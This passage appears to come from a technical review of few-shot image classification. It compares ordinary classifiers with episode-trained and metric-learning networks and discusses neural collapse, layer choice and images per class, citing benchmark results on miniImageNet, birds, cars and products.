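With the deeper network, the ordinary classifier scored higher on 5-shot miniImageNet tasks. On birds, it closed most of the 5-shot gap but stayed seven to eight points behind on 1-shot tasks. To explain the effect of depth, Chen, Wang and colleagues measured how spread out each bird species was in feature space. The spread fell as the networks got deeper, which left less for distance training to improve.

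They also trained on miniImageNet and tested on birds. With five examples per species, the ordinary classifier scored 65.6%, Prototypical Networks 62.0% and Matching Networks 53.1%. The ordinary classifier could adapt to the birds through its new classification layer. Matching Networks improved significantly when given one too.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, trained a 12-layer ResNet as an ordinary classifier, froze it and fitted logistic regression to the labelled examples of each task. On miniImageNet they scored 62.0% with one labelled example per class and 79.6% with five, about the same as the best specialised method they compared against (62.6% and 78.6%). On tieredImageNet, which draws its training and test classes from different broad categories, they beat all earlier methods by about three percentage points.

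Both teams label new images with a trained layer, so their main scores are not nearest-neighbour scores. When Tian and colleagues replaced logistic regression with the nearest neighbour in Euclidean distance, 5-shot miniImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 70.0%. With one example per class, most of the difference came from the varying lengths of the feature vectors, and L2 normalisation largely removed it. Chen, Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern with a 4-layer network and cosine distance. Nearest neighbour was two points more accurate than their trained layer with one example per class and six points less accurate with five. These results support the ordinary classifier's features more than plain distance between single images.

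Nearest-centroid comparisons are more relevant. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Baseline*, and Laenen and Bertinetto both trained 12-layer ResNets in different ways and labelled new miniImageNet images by the nearest centroid. Laenen and Bertinetto also centred and normalised the features.

| Training method | Tested by | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | Chen, Liu and colleagues | 58.9% | 77.8% |
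| Prototypical Networks | Chen, Liu and colleagues | 53.8% | 75.7% |
| Ordinary classifier, then episodes | Chen, Liu and colleagues | 63.2% | 79.3% |
| Ordinary classifier | Laenen and Bertinetto | 62.2% | 78.3% |
| Prototypical Networks, original episodes | Laenen and Bertinetto | 59.8% | 75.4% |
| Prototypical Networks, best episodes found | Laenen and Bertinetto | 61.3% | 77.8% |
| NCA | Laenen and Bertinetto | 62.6% | 78.3% |

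An ordinary classifier beat Prototypical Networks in both studies, and NCA only tied with the ordinary classifier here. NCA did lead by 2.5 points on 1-shot tasks from CIFAR-FS, another set of small photographs, and by 1.7 on tieredImageNet. Training the distance on top of an ordinary classifier still added four points with one example per class, but much less with five.

### Why the results conflict

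The choice of baseline accounts for much of the disagreement. Papers from 2016 to 2019 report accuracies of 28.9%, 36.6%, 41.1% and 44.2% for nearest-neighbour matching on classifier features in 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet tasks. Some of this 15.3-point spread comes from different choices of test classes, but the spread is three times the gain that Matching Networks first showed on this dataset.

The evidence from the large Omniglot gap has a similar weakness. Vinyals and colleagues got 86.0% on 5-way 1-shot tasks when they fitted a new softmax layer to their classifier's features and fine-tuned it. Chen, Wang and colleagues got 94.9% with much the same method, compared with 97.8% for Matching Networks. They chose when to stop training by checking accuracy on classes outside the training set, which peaked after only five passes through the data. A classifier trained for longer would probably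 have overfitted to the training characters, which have only 20 drawings each.

Episodes also waste information. A typical episode for Prototypical Networks has 20 classes, with 5 labelled examples and 15 queries each. Laenen and Bertinetto note that the Prototypical Networks loss uses only distances between queries and labelled examples, which gives 1,500 same-class pairs, while NCA uses all 3,800 same-class pairs in the same 400 images. When they randomly left out pairs while training NCA, its accuracy fell to roughly that of the episode-based methods using the same number of pairs. So the early methods had a sensible loss but used their training data inefficiently.

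The number of classes compared at once also matters. An ordinary miniImageNet classifier separates 64 classes in every step, while an episode often has five. Tian and colleagues tested this by training a network on many small classification tasks with separate output layers, and its 1-shot score fell from 62.0% to 58.5%. Snell and colleagues also found that episodes with more classes work better.

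Chen, Liu and colleagues found a more basic trade-off. They trained one network only on episodes and another as a classifier before training it on episodes, then tested both on 1-shot tasks with unseen images. The episode-only network was slightly better on the training classes, at 86.7% against 86.4%, but much worse on new classes, at 58.5% against 63.3%. A distance trained on some classes can therefore overfit to them, even when it works well on new images of them. They also reshuffled the classes of a smaller version of tieredImageNet so that training and test classes came from the same broad categories. The gain from adding episodes to an ordinary classifier rose from 1.5 points to 4.2, which suggests that a trained distance helps most when the new classes resemble the old ones.

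### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly accept that ordinary training can match training on episodes, and argue about when. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Meta-Learning Out?*, argue that the comparison is unfair. Labelling a character as one of about 1,600 takes more information than labelling it as one of five, so the ordinary classifier gets more supervision from the same images. To even this out, they corrupted some of the labels. With clean labels, ordinary training and MAML, which trains a network on small tasks so that it adapts quickly to new ones, both scored 94.5% on 5-way 1-shot Omniglot tasks. With 30% of the labels wrong, ordinary training fell to 64.7% and MAML to 80.7%.

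They also prove a tighter upper bound on the error of small-task training, but the scores were equal with clean labels, so a tighter bound need not mean a smaller error. MAML retrains the network on each new task and doesn't compare distances, so the result supports training on small tasks more than training a distance.

Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026), in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, question how much the learned distance contributes. They tested Matching Networks, Prototypical Networks and a related method on eight datasets. Training on other classes of the same dataset raised accuracy by 33.4 points on average over no prior training, and training on a different dataset raised it by 23.8. Nearly 10 points of the usual benchmark gain therefore depend on the training images looking like the test images. This weakens the claim that these networks learn a general measure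 of similarity, although most of the gain survived the change of dataset.

Other researchers now build the distance into the classification loss. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) reports that losses using length-normalised vectors beat plain cross-entropy in classification accuracy in every comparison. It also covers networks trained with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls the features of same-class images together and pushes those of other images away. On three of four datasets, comparing these networks' features with one fixed prototype per class was as accurate as a linear probe, and on the fourth, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it was 2.0 points better. Training for distance evidently makes distance a good classifier on the training classes, which is an easier test than new classes.

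## The case that the last hidden layer is fitted to its training classes

On this third view, distances between last-hidden-layer features may separate the training classes well because the layer has discarded image information that doesn't help tell those classes apart. The layer would therefore be the most specialised part of the network apart from the class scores, and the least suitable hidden layer for a nearest-neighbour test on new classes.

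### General and specific layers

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured how specialised each layer was. They split the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into two halves, A and B, each with about 645,000 images, and trained an eight-layer AlexNet-style network on each half. They copied the first few layers of network A, froze them, and trained new layers on top to recognise the B classes. If the hybrid performed as well as the network trained on B, they counted the copied layers as general.

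A shortfall could arise because the copied layers were specific to A, or because the new layers did not fit well with frozen layers that had been trained alongside different ones. To separate these causes, the team also copied layers from network B, froze them and retrained the rest on B's own task. Any loss in that control had to come from the poor fit between the frozen and retrained layers.

When layers trained on classes A were copied and frozen, and the layers above them were retrained on classes B, layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly. In layers 3 to 5, most of the loss in accuracy came from breaking the fit between the copied layers and those above them. In layers 6 and 7, most of it came from features specific to A. Layer 7 is the last hidden layer, so copying everything up to it amounts to training a linear classifier on penultimate-layer features, here with about 1,290 images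 per class. The resulting accuracy was about 8 percentage points below the 62.5% of the network trained on B throughout. When A contained only man-made things and B only natural ones, the drop was 25 points.

An 8-point loss is modest, and even the features from the dissimilar half did better than random weights. But a new classification layer trained on 1,290 images per class can make up for much of the mismatch between the features and the new classes. A nearest-neighbour rule has no weights to adjust, so it would probably lose more accuracy.

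### Neural collapse

Training usually continues after a network labels every training image correctly, because the loss keeps falling as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied the features in this last phase. They trained three network designs on seven datasets, including ImageNet, for 300 or 350 passes through the data. Throughout, they saw the same four trends, which they named neural collapse.

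1. The features of all training images of a class converge on one point, the class mean μ_c.
2. The class means spread out evenly around the overall mean μ_G. They end up at equal distances from it and at equal angles to each other, as far apart as possible. With C classes, the cosine between any two is −1/(C − 1). Three classes form an equilateral triangle, and 1,000 classes sit almost at right angles to one another.
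3. The weight vector of each class in the classification layer converges on the centred class mean, μ_c − μ_G, up to a scale factor that all classes share.
4. The network's answer converges on the class whose mean is nearest in Euclidean distance.

The usual measure of the first trend, NC1, compares the spread within classes with the spread between them:

NC1 = Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

Σ_W is the covariance of the features around their own class means, and Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean. The dagger marks the pseudoinverse, which is roughly the matrix equivalent of a reciprocal, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. With a single feature, both covariances are ordinary variances. Suppose class A has images at 0 and 2, and class B has images at 8 and 10. The class means are 1 and 9, the overall mean is 5, Σ_W is 1 and Σ_B is 16, so NC1 is 1/(16 × 2), or about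 0.031. If every image moves halfway towards its class mean, NC1 falls to about 0.008, and it reaches zero at full collapse, when every image is at its class mean.

The fourth trend follows from the others. With the weights from the third, the score of class c becomes a positive multiple of (μ_c − μ_G)·(x − μ_G), plus a constant that is the same for every class. By the second trend, the vectors μ_c − μ_G all have the same length, so the one closest to x − μ_G gives the largest product. The class with the highest score is therefore the one with the nearest mean, and by the end of training the network acts as a nearest-centroid classifier for its training classes, although nobody designed it to. Papyan and colleagues also found that the share of test images on which the highest score and the nearest mean gave different classes fell towards zero.

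They also report that collapse is associated with better test accuracy on the training classes. Between the first moment of zero training error and the end of training, test accuracy rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points. On ImageNet, VGG gained almost three points, but ResNet fell from 65.4% to 64.5% and DenseNet from 65.0% to 62.4%.

### What collapse would do to new classes

If a network has a single training class for airliners, full collapse gives every training photograph of an airliner the same feature vector, whatever the number of engines or the shape of the tail. Photographs of two different airliner models would then probably land near that point, so the nearest labelled example could come from either model. Full collapse also spaces the class means evenly, which puts tabby cats as far from Persian cats as from fire engines, so the distances no longer show which classes resemble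 each other.

The argument has gaps, however. Collapse is a property of training images, and a photograph of something unlike any training class may land between several class means, where its position could still identify it. Shrinking also does no harm by itself, because if every difference among airliner photographs shrinks to a hundredth of its size, each photograph keeps the same nearest neighbour. Two new classes merge only if the details that distinguish them shrink more than irrelevant ones such as the lighting. No label depends on those details, so training does not favour preserving them, but nothing obvious would make it remove them before the irrelevant ones.

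### The case that collapse helps

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021) draw the opposite conclusion from the same phenomenon in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*. They argue that a network that gathers many classes into tight clusters will do the same for unseen classes, and that this explains why ordinary classifiers do well with few labelled examples.

Their proof has two steps. First, if the training images of a class form a tight cluster, new images of that class should too, and the difference in tightness shrinks as the number of training images per class grows. Second, they treat the classes themselves as random draws from a larger population. Tight clusters for many training classes then imply, on average, tight clusters for new classes from that population, and the difference shrinks as the number of training classes grows.

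The proof assumes that new classes come from the same population as the training classes, which is true for a random split of miniImageNet but not for a network trained on dogs and tested on aircraft. Its bound is also useful only if the network keeps the means of every pair of classes some minimum distance apart. According to the argument about merging airliners, the network doesn't do this, and Galanti and colleagues accept that nothing guarantees it will.

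Networks were trained on between 5 and 60 classes and tested on new classes from the same dataset. For each test, a linear classifier was fitted by ridge regression to a few labelled images of the new classes. On four datasets, training on more classes made the clusters of new classes tighter and raised 5-shot accuracy. Each added class presumably brought its own images, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more classes from the effect of more data. The clusters of new classes stayed much looser than those of the training classes, except on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters.

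Galanti and colleagues trained networks on miniImageNet for 90 to 100 epochs with a falling learning rate, and these scored 72.4% on 5-shot tasks. When they picked a network from the first 60 epochs, to avoid overfitting to the training images and classes, it scored 74.7%. The last part of training, when collapse should be most advanced, seems to have lowered accuracy by about two points.

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) also disputes the first step. It reports that the features of an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, collapsed on the training images but not on test images of the same classes. It also describes several settings where more collapse on the training images went with worse results on both the original task and new ones.

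### The case that collapse hurts

The best direct evidence on nearest-neighbour classification comes from *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* by Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), who trained 50-layer ResNets on ImageNet with nine losses, eight networks for each. They then froze the networks and classified images from eight other datasets using the penultimate-layer features, with both a linear classifier and k-NN. The labelled examples were the full training sets of those datasets, so these are not few-shot results.

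Class separation measures how tightly the ImageNet classes cluster. It is one minus the ratio of the average cosine distance within classes to the average cosine distance overall. Its value is 0 if images of the same class are, on average, no closer to each other than images in general, and 1 if the features of each class all point in the same direction.

| Loss used on ImageNet | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | k-NN, food dishes | k-NN, car models | k-NN, pet breeds |
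|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.9% | 28.9% | 88.8% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 59.2% | 27.3% | 91.5% |
| Dropout | 77.5% | 0.461 | 58.4% | 27.8% | 91.1% |
| Penalty on large scores | 77.7% | 0.601 | 52.5% | 22.4% | 90.8% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 45.5% | 19.0% | 87.0% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 27.7% | 9.1% | 82.6% |

*Label smoothing sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%. Dropout removes features at random during training.*

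The ordinary loss gave the lowest ImageNet accuracy but the best features for most other datasets, with both classifiers. Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average linear accuracy on the other datasets was −0.93. Cosine softmax, which trains angles directly by computing scores from length-normalised features and weights, made k-NN much worse on food and cars. It is close to the loss that Qi, Brown and Lowe used for imprinting. The k-NN result counts against the idea that a distance trained on one set of classes will work for others.

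The nine losses differ in more than class separation, so something else could explain the correlation. To test this, Kornblith and colleagues kept cosine softmax and changed only its temperature, the number that divides the cosines before the softmax. When they raised it from 0.05 to 0.08, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 77.6% while class separation rose from 0.634 to 0.770. The accuracy of a linear classifier on car models fell from 38.6% to 25.7%. At the lowest temperature, 0.01, ImageNet accuracy was 74.9%, but accuracy on cars was 62.9%, higher than with any of the nine losses in the main comparison.

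They described the more separated features as "overfit" to the training classes rather than to the training images. To support this, they discarded each network's classification layer and fitted a new one for the same 1,000 ImageNet classes, using 40,000 images from outside the training set. The features from the ordinary loss, which were best for other datasets, were the worst in this test. The results on pet breeds fit the same explanation, since 25 of the 37 breeds are ImageNet classes and slightly more separation helped on that dataset.

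The damage was also confined to the last third of the network, as the nine losses produced similar features in the earlier layers. When Kornblith and colleagues retrained whole networks on the new datasets, average accuracy varied only from 85.1% to 86.4% across the losses. The comparison of layers suggests that features from an earlier layer might have been less affected, but they ran their frozen-feature classifiers only on the penultimate layer.

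These results conflict less with the previous ones than they seem to. Galanti and colleagues varied the number of training classes and kept the loss fixed, while Kornblith and colleagues did the reverse. In the first experiment, networks with more training classes collapsed less on those classes, because the task was harder, and did better on new ones. In both studies, the networks whose training classes were less tightly clustered had more useful features. Tight clusters of new classes make features useful, but tight clusters of training classes don't reliably predict them. However, Kornblith and colleagues cite a few-shot study on miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS in which more class separation raised accuracy, and another in which the more accurate networks had less separation.

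### Changing collapse within one network

In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) tried to produce strong and weak collapse at different depths of the same network. They trained on 100 ImageNet classes and inserted a two-layer projector between the body of the network, which they call the encoder, and the classification layer.

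In the encoder, they added a loss term that grows as an image's features approach those of the nearest other image in the batch, which keeps the features spread out. They also replaced batch normalisation, which rescales features using statistics from the whole batch, with a method that treats each image separately. To have the opposite effect in the projector, they fixed its weights in the evenly spaced arrangement described in the second trend and normalised its output. They then trained linear probes on both parts for eight other datasets.

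| Network | Features from | NC1 | Average error on the other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Encoder | 2.175 | 41.9% |
| VGG17 | Projector | 0.393 | 66.4% |
| VGG17 without the changes | Last hidden layer | 0.766 | 49.5% |
| ResNet18 | Encoder | 1.762 | 47.7% |
| ResNet18 | Projector | 0.341 | 63.1% |
| ResNet18 without the changes | Last hidden layer | 1.110 | 49.4% |

In both networks, the more collapsed features were much worse for identifying new classes but better for detecting images that belong to none of the training classes. Tight clusters make such images easier to detect. With VGG17, a test threshold that accepted 95% of images from the training classes also accepted 88% of images from outside them when using encoder features, but only 65% when using the more collapsed projector features.

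The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of collapse, because the encoder and the projector differ in depth as well as in NC1, and the projector's fixed weights may lose information for reasons unrelated to collapse. NC1 also doesn't predict the error reliably. A version of VGG17 with all the changes except the new normalisation had looser encoder features than the unmodified network (NC1 of 1.401 against 0.766) but a higher error (52.0% against 49.5%). The full method improved on the unmodified network by less than two points for ResNet18 and by almost nothing for a small transformer. Still, when Harun and colleagues measured VGG17 layer by layer, the layers with stronger collapse tended to have higher error on new classes (a correlation of magnitude 0.60).

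### How far ordinary networks collapse

The argument matters less for most published nearest-neighbour scores if networks in ordinary use hardly collapse. Kornblith and colleagues measured a separation of 0.349 with the ordinary loss, on a scale where 1 is full collapse, which suggests that a standard ImageNet network is far from full collapse. They also found that its separation peaks early in training and then declines.

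*Neural Collapse by Design* explains that training can keep lowering its objective by rescaling weights and features, without bringing the images of a class together. If a network halves all its class weights and doubles all its features, the scores stay the same but the usual penalty on large weights shrinks. The paper's two losses prevent this by using length-normalised vectors. One compares each class's weight vector with all the images in a batch, and the other counts only images of other classes in the denominator of the softmax. Networks trained with these losses come within 5% of full collapse on the standard measures.

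These networks also transferred better to other tasks, with an average relative improvement of 5.5%. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Kornblith and colleagues, whose cosine softmax also normalised features and weights but gave worse transfer. Differences in tuning may well explain the disagreement, since the temperature sweep shows that one setting can change transfer a lot without affecting accuracy on the original classes. It is also possible that partial collapse hurts transfer and nearly complete collapse doesn't, but squared error produced the highest separation of the nine losses and the worst features, which is evidence against that. For now, the 2026 result shows that strong collapse and good transfer can occur together.

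Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, looked for neural collapse in networks trained in the usual way and didn't find it. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s on two tasks, telling land birds from water birds and blond from non-blond hair. NC1 dropped in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. Its values on training and held-out images were within a factor of ten. They got the same result with a transformer on two language tasks.

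The finding carries over only partly to the nearest-neighbour test. The tasks had two classes and the networks were already trained on ImageNet, which differs from learning 1,000 classes from scratch. Hill and colleagues also computed NC1 on the 100,352 numbers per image that ResNet-50 produces before it averages each of its 2,048 maps. Averaging removes variation in where things appear in the picture, so the 2,048 features used for nearest-neighbour classification may be more collapsed than the features they measured. They did not test new classes.

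Collapse does occur under the right conditions. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained networks with six fully connected hidden layers and no convolutions for 300 epochs, using squared error because it encourages collapse. NC1 in the last hidden layer fell from 21.3 to 0.034 on CIFAR-10 and from 48.1 to 0.0013 on CIFAR-100. Once training began, NC1 was also lower in deeper layers than in earlier ones. Variation within a class disappears partly because some units give zero for every training image of that class, so they can't help to tell those images apart. By the end of training on CIFAR-100, an average of 56% of the last hidden layer's units did this for a given class, up from 20% before training.

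Papyan and colleagues also favoured collapse by training without data augmentation, the random cropping, flipping and recolouring that makes training images harder to fit. A network from a public library, trained on augmented ImageNet images with the ordinary loss, is probably at most partly collapsed. For such a network, the claim that the last layer erases differences within a class is too strong, but the milder claim that the layer favours its training classes still has good support.

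### Which layer separates new classes best

*The Tunnel Effect* (2023) proposes that a large enough network splits into two groups of layers during training. The first group, the extractor, produces features that already let a linear classifier separate the training classes. The second, the tunnel, only compresses these features, which makes them less useful for data unlike the training set. If this is right, the best features for new classes come from the extractor's last layer, not from the penultimate layer, which is at the end of the tunnel.

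In an early transfer study, Donahue, Jia and colleagues got slightly better results one layer below the last hidden layer than at the last hidden layer itself, which hinted that the last one is fitted to its training classes. Gerritz, Dyballa and Zucker (2024), in *Zero-Shot Generalization Across Architectures for Visual Classification*, compared layers using distances between features, on classes the networks had not been trained on. They further trained seven networks with ImageNet weights to recognise 15 Chinese calligraphers from images of single characters. Then they computed features at each layer for 500 images from each of five other calligraphers and grouped the images with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a few moving centres. They scored how well the clusters matched the true calligraphers, with 1 for a perfect match.

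Two of the seven networks were convolutional. At its best layer, ResNet-50 scored 0.62 for the new calligraphers and 0.88 for those it had trained on, and ConvNeXt V2, a more recent design, scored 0.63 and 0.92. ConvNeXt V2 was four points more accurate on the training calligraphers (99% against 95%), but its score for the new ones was almost the same. For ResNet-50 and three of the other networks, an intermediate layer was best. A second measure, the share of an image's nearest neighbours that come from its own class, gave the same best layer in almost every case. The team repeated the test with 15 classes of CIFAR-100 for training and five kinds of flower as new classes, and the curves had similar shapes.

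*A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization* (Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker, 2024) extended the test with linear probes. ConvNeXt V2 was the only fully convolutional network in this study. Its cluster score on the five kinds of flower was 0.15 at best, compared with 0.79 on the training classes, but a linear probe classified 80% of the flowers correctly, compared with 94% for the training classes. Most of the information needed to tell the flowers apart was therefore still in the network, though the flowers did not form separate clusters. The last layer was best in some networks, but in many an earlier one was, and a network usually had the same best layer on both datasets. The linear probes showed a similar pattern across layers to the two distance measures.

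This supports the tunnel hypothesis for some networks, with two reservations. All the networks had only 15 classes in the last stage of their training, and Galanti and colleagues' results imply that features should transfer worst to new classes when there are few training classes. Further training also changes the last layers most, so the intermediate layers may have done well because they kept features learned from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If so, the experiment compares training on many classes with training on few as much as it compares depths.

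### What would settle the question

No study so far has run the necessary test, a k-NN comparison of layers in a network trained on many classes. Kornblith and colleagues used k-NN and 1,000 training classes, but tested only one layer. Harun and colleagues compared layers, but with linear probes and 100 training classes. Dyballa and colleagues compared layers by distance, but after training on 15 classes.

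To decide whether the penultimate layer is the right one to probe, researchers would need to train convolutional networks from scratch on, say, 50, 200 and 1,000 classes, with and without data augmentation, and save them at several points in training. At each layer, they would measure NC1 on the training images and run a nearest-neighbour test and a linear probe on the same new classes. They would have to choose the best layer on one group of new classes and report its score on another, because picking the best of many layers on the test classes biases the comparison in favour of earlier layers. They would also have to reduce every layer to the same number of features, since early layers have far fewer maps than late ones.

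If the nearest-neighbour score and the linear probe both peaked below the last hidden layer even with 1,000 training classes, the upper layers would be discarding information, and the usual test would understate what the network has learned. If only the nearest-neighbour score peaked earlier, the last hidden layer would still contain the information, but arranged to suit the training classes. If both peaked at the last hidden layer with many training classes, that layer would be the right choice for ImageNet networks, and the intermediate-layer peaks reported in 2024 would be a result of training on 15 classes.

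## Effect of the number of images per training class

Adding images to each training class could make the features more or less useful for classifying new classes. A network trained on 600 photographs of robins instead of 30 has more evidence about which differences between photographs matter, and some of what it learns may apply to new birds. But it may also place the robins' features closer together and lose details that new classes need. Horiguchi, Ikami and Aizawa (2017), in *Significance of Softmax-based Features in Comparison to Distance Metric Learning-based Features*, found that classifiers gained more from extra images than metric learning did, and concluded that a classifier's features are better when each training class has many images, while metric learning is as good or better when each has few.

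### Classifiers against metric learning on three datasets

Horiguchi and colleagues thought that earlier papers had compared classifiers unfairly with metric-learning networks. Some papers had trained the metric-learning network on the target dataset but the classifier only on ImageNet, and others had used different networks for the two methods. Horiguchi and colleagues therefore used GoogLeNet with ImageNet weights for both, and trained it further on about half the classes of each dataset. They tested on the other half with Recall@1, the share of test images whose nearest other test image belongs to the same class.

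The datasets were 200 species of birds, 196 models of car, and Stanford Online Products, which has 22,634 items for sale. GoogLeNet's 1,024 penultimate-layer features were reduced to 64 to match the size of the metric-learning features. Three methods were used: principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the features vary most; a random projection; or a 64-unit layer added to the network before training. The reduced features were then L2-normalised.

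| Features (64 numbers per image) | Birds, 59 images per training class | Cars, 82 | Products, 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, PCA | 51.1 | 69.4 | 62.4 |
| Classifier, random projection | 47.5 | 63.5 | 54.3 |
| Classifier, added layer | 49.0 | 66.7 | 61.3 |
| Classifier, added layer with dropout | 48.0 | 67.9 | 62.5 |
| Metric learning, lifted structure | 43.6 | 53.0 | 62.5 |
| Metric learning, N-pair | 45.4 | 53.9 | 66.4 |
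| Metric learning, clustering loss | 48.2 | 58.1 | 67.0 |

*Recall@1 on new classes, in per cent.*

The classifier scored 2.9 points higher on birds and 11.3 points higher on cars, but 4.5 points lower on products. Grouping the test images with k-means gave the same pattern. Normalised mutual information, which measures how well the groups match the true classes on a scale from 0 to 100, was 60.8 for the classifier against 59.2 on birds, 60.4 against 59.0 on cars, and 87.9 against 89.5 on products.

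The metric-learning figures are weaker evidence than the classifier's, because Horiguchi and colleagues copied them from an earlier paper. They reran only lifted structure, which compares all the pairs of images in a batch, and got slightly lower scores than the published ones (42.7, 50.5 and 61.0). Lifted structure tied with the classifier on products. When they varied the number of features kept, the two stayed almost level on that dataset, and the classifier stayed ahead on birds and cars.

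Horiguchi and colleagues also tested a distance that ignores any change in the features that leaves the network's probabilities the same, such as a change in feature 2 of the earlier two-feature example. With 1,024 features and 100 training species, this discards all but 99 dimensions. The clustering score on new birds fell from 61.1 to 59.3, whereas L2 normalisation raised it to 62.0. The discarded dimensions evidently helped a little to tell new species apart.

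### Cutting the number of images per class

The most obvious difference between Products and the other two datasets is that Products has fewer images per class, and Horiguchi and colleagues suspected that this caused the reversal. To test this, they kept all the training classes of birds and cars but used 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the images in each. The smallest sets had about three images per bird species and four per car model. They trained the classifier and lifted structure on every set and tested both on the same new classes as before.

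With three or four images per class, the two methods scored about the same. The classifier pulled further ahead as the number of images rose. This supports part of the paper's conclusion, since the classifier benefited more from extra images, and those images improved its features for classes it had never seen. But metric learning did not clearly beat the classifier at any size, so the experiment did not reproduce the classifier's defeat on products. It could hardly have done so, because the only metric-learning method it tested had tied with the classifier there. It left out N-pair and the clustering loss, the two methods that beat the classifier on products.

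### Why few images might hurt a classifier

A likely reason is that a classifier has to learn a weight vector for every training class from that class's images alone. On products, a classification layer on GoogLeNet's 1,024 features has about 11.6 million weights and 59,551 training images, or 195 weights per image. On birds, it has 102,400 weights and 5,864 images, or 17 per image. A weight vector learned from five photographs will partly reflect their lighting and background, and training then pulls the network's features towards a poor target.

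A pairwise loss compares images directly, without weight vectors. The products training set contains 1.8 billion possible pairs, nearly all of them between images of different classes. These pairs are still useful for learning to tell items apart.

The two kinds of loss have more in common than this suggests, however. Boudiaf, Rony and colleagues (2020), in *A unifying mutual information view of metric learning*, showed that a comparison between images is hidden inside the ordinary classification loss. Leaving out the constants b, the loss over n training images is

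loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ w_yᵢ·xᵢ + (1/n) Σᵢ log Σ_c exp(w_c·xᵢ)

where yᵢ is the class of image i. The first part pulls each image towards its own class's weights, and the second pushes it away from the weights of every class. Boudiaf and colleagues add a penalty (λ/2) Σ_c ‖w_c‖² to the first part and subtract it from the second, which leaves the total unchanged. The first part is then smallest when

w_c = (1/λn) × (the sum of the feature vectors of class c)

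so the best weight vector for this part points along the class average. Putting it back into the first part gives

−(1/2λn²) Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ·xⱼ, where j runs over the images of the same class as i

This is a sum over pairs of images, and it falls as images of the same class become more alike. Treating the second part in a similar way gives a complete pairwise loss that is never greater than the classification loss. Training a classifier therefore also tends to reduce a pairwise loss, with the weight vectors standing in for the other images of each class. Boudiaf and colleagues argue that the two approaches differ mainly in how easy they are to optimise, since pairwise losses need a careful choice of pairs.

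The equivalence depends on the weight vectors keeping up with the class averages, and on products they may not have. Horiguchi and colleagues used batches of 128 images and at most 20,000 training steps on every dataset. Counting repeats, 20,000 steps cover about 25,600 images of each bird species but only about 226 of each product. They considered this enough training for all three datasets. If it wasn't enough for products, the classifier lost there because there were so many classes, not because each had few images. This problem wouldn't show up in the experiment on birds and cars, which never had more than 100 classes.

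### What changed along with the images per class

When Horiguchi and colleagues cut the birds training set to 5%, they left only about 290 images in total. A classifier might do badly with 290 images however they are divided among classes, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of images per class from the effect of training set size. Comparing the datasets doesn't separate them either, since products has over 100 times as many classes as birds and ten times as many images. The tests also differ. Each bird image has about 58 other test images of its species to match, while each product image has only about four of the same product, so products has few labelled examples per new class as well as few images per training class.

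Much of the networks' accuracy came from pretraining on ImageNet. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) measured the Recall@1 of networks with ImageNet weights and no training on these datasets. With 512-dimensional features, GoogLeNet scored 41.1% on birds, 33.9% on cars and 45.2% on products. The lifted-structure result on birds, 43.6% with 64-dimensional features, is only slightly higher. With only 290 training images, two networks that start from the same weights may finish with similar scores because neither has changed much, even if one loss is better than the other.

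Other evidence also suggests that pretraining matters most when data is scarce. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) reports that with few examples, ImageNet weights gave a large benefit on every dataset, but on many of them the benefit faded quickly as examples were added. In classifying aircraft models, a network trained from random weights caught up with a pretrained one at 16 images per class. Horiguchi and colleagues' smallest training sets had far fewer images per class, and at that size pretraining probably hides most of the difference between losses.

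### Later comparisons

Musgrave and colleagues argued that much of the metric-learning literature was unreliable. Papers had changed the network, the number of features, the image cropping and the optimiser along with the loss, and most had tuned their settings on the test classes. BN-Inception, a later version of GoogLeNet, scored 51.1% on birds before any training on them, ten points above GoogLeNet, so an improvement from changing the network could be mistaken for one from a better loss. *Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms* (2019) had made much the same criticism.

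In the 2017 results, Horiguchi and colleagues treated the clustering loss as a GoogLeNet method, but Zhai and Wu (2018), in *Classification is a Strong Baseline for Deep Metric Learning*, list the same scores under BN-Inception. If Zhai and Wu are right, the best metric-learning result on products was partly due to a stronger network. N-pair, which both papers list under GoogLeNet, still beat the classifier on products by 3.9 points.

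Zhai and Wu trained the classifier with cosine softmax at a temperature of 0.05 and put several images of each class into every batch, 25 for birds and cars and 5 for products. With a ResNet-50 and 512 features, the change to the batches raised Recall@1 on birds from 59.5% to 61.3%.

Musgrave and colleagues compared 13 losses by training BN-Inception with each one. They tuned each loss by automatic search on held-out training classes and averaged ten runs with the best settings. The contrastive loss, which pulls same-class pairs together and pushes other pairs apart, did about as well as losses published up to 13 years later.

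| Comparison | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
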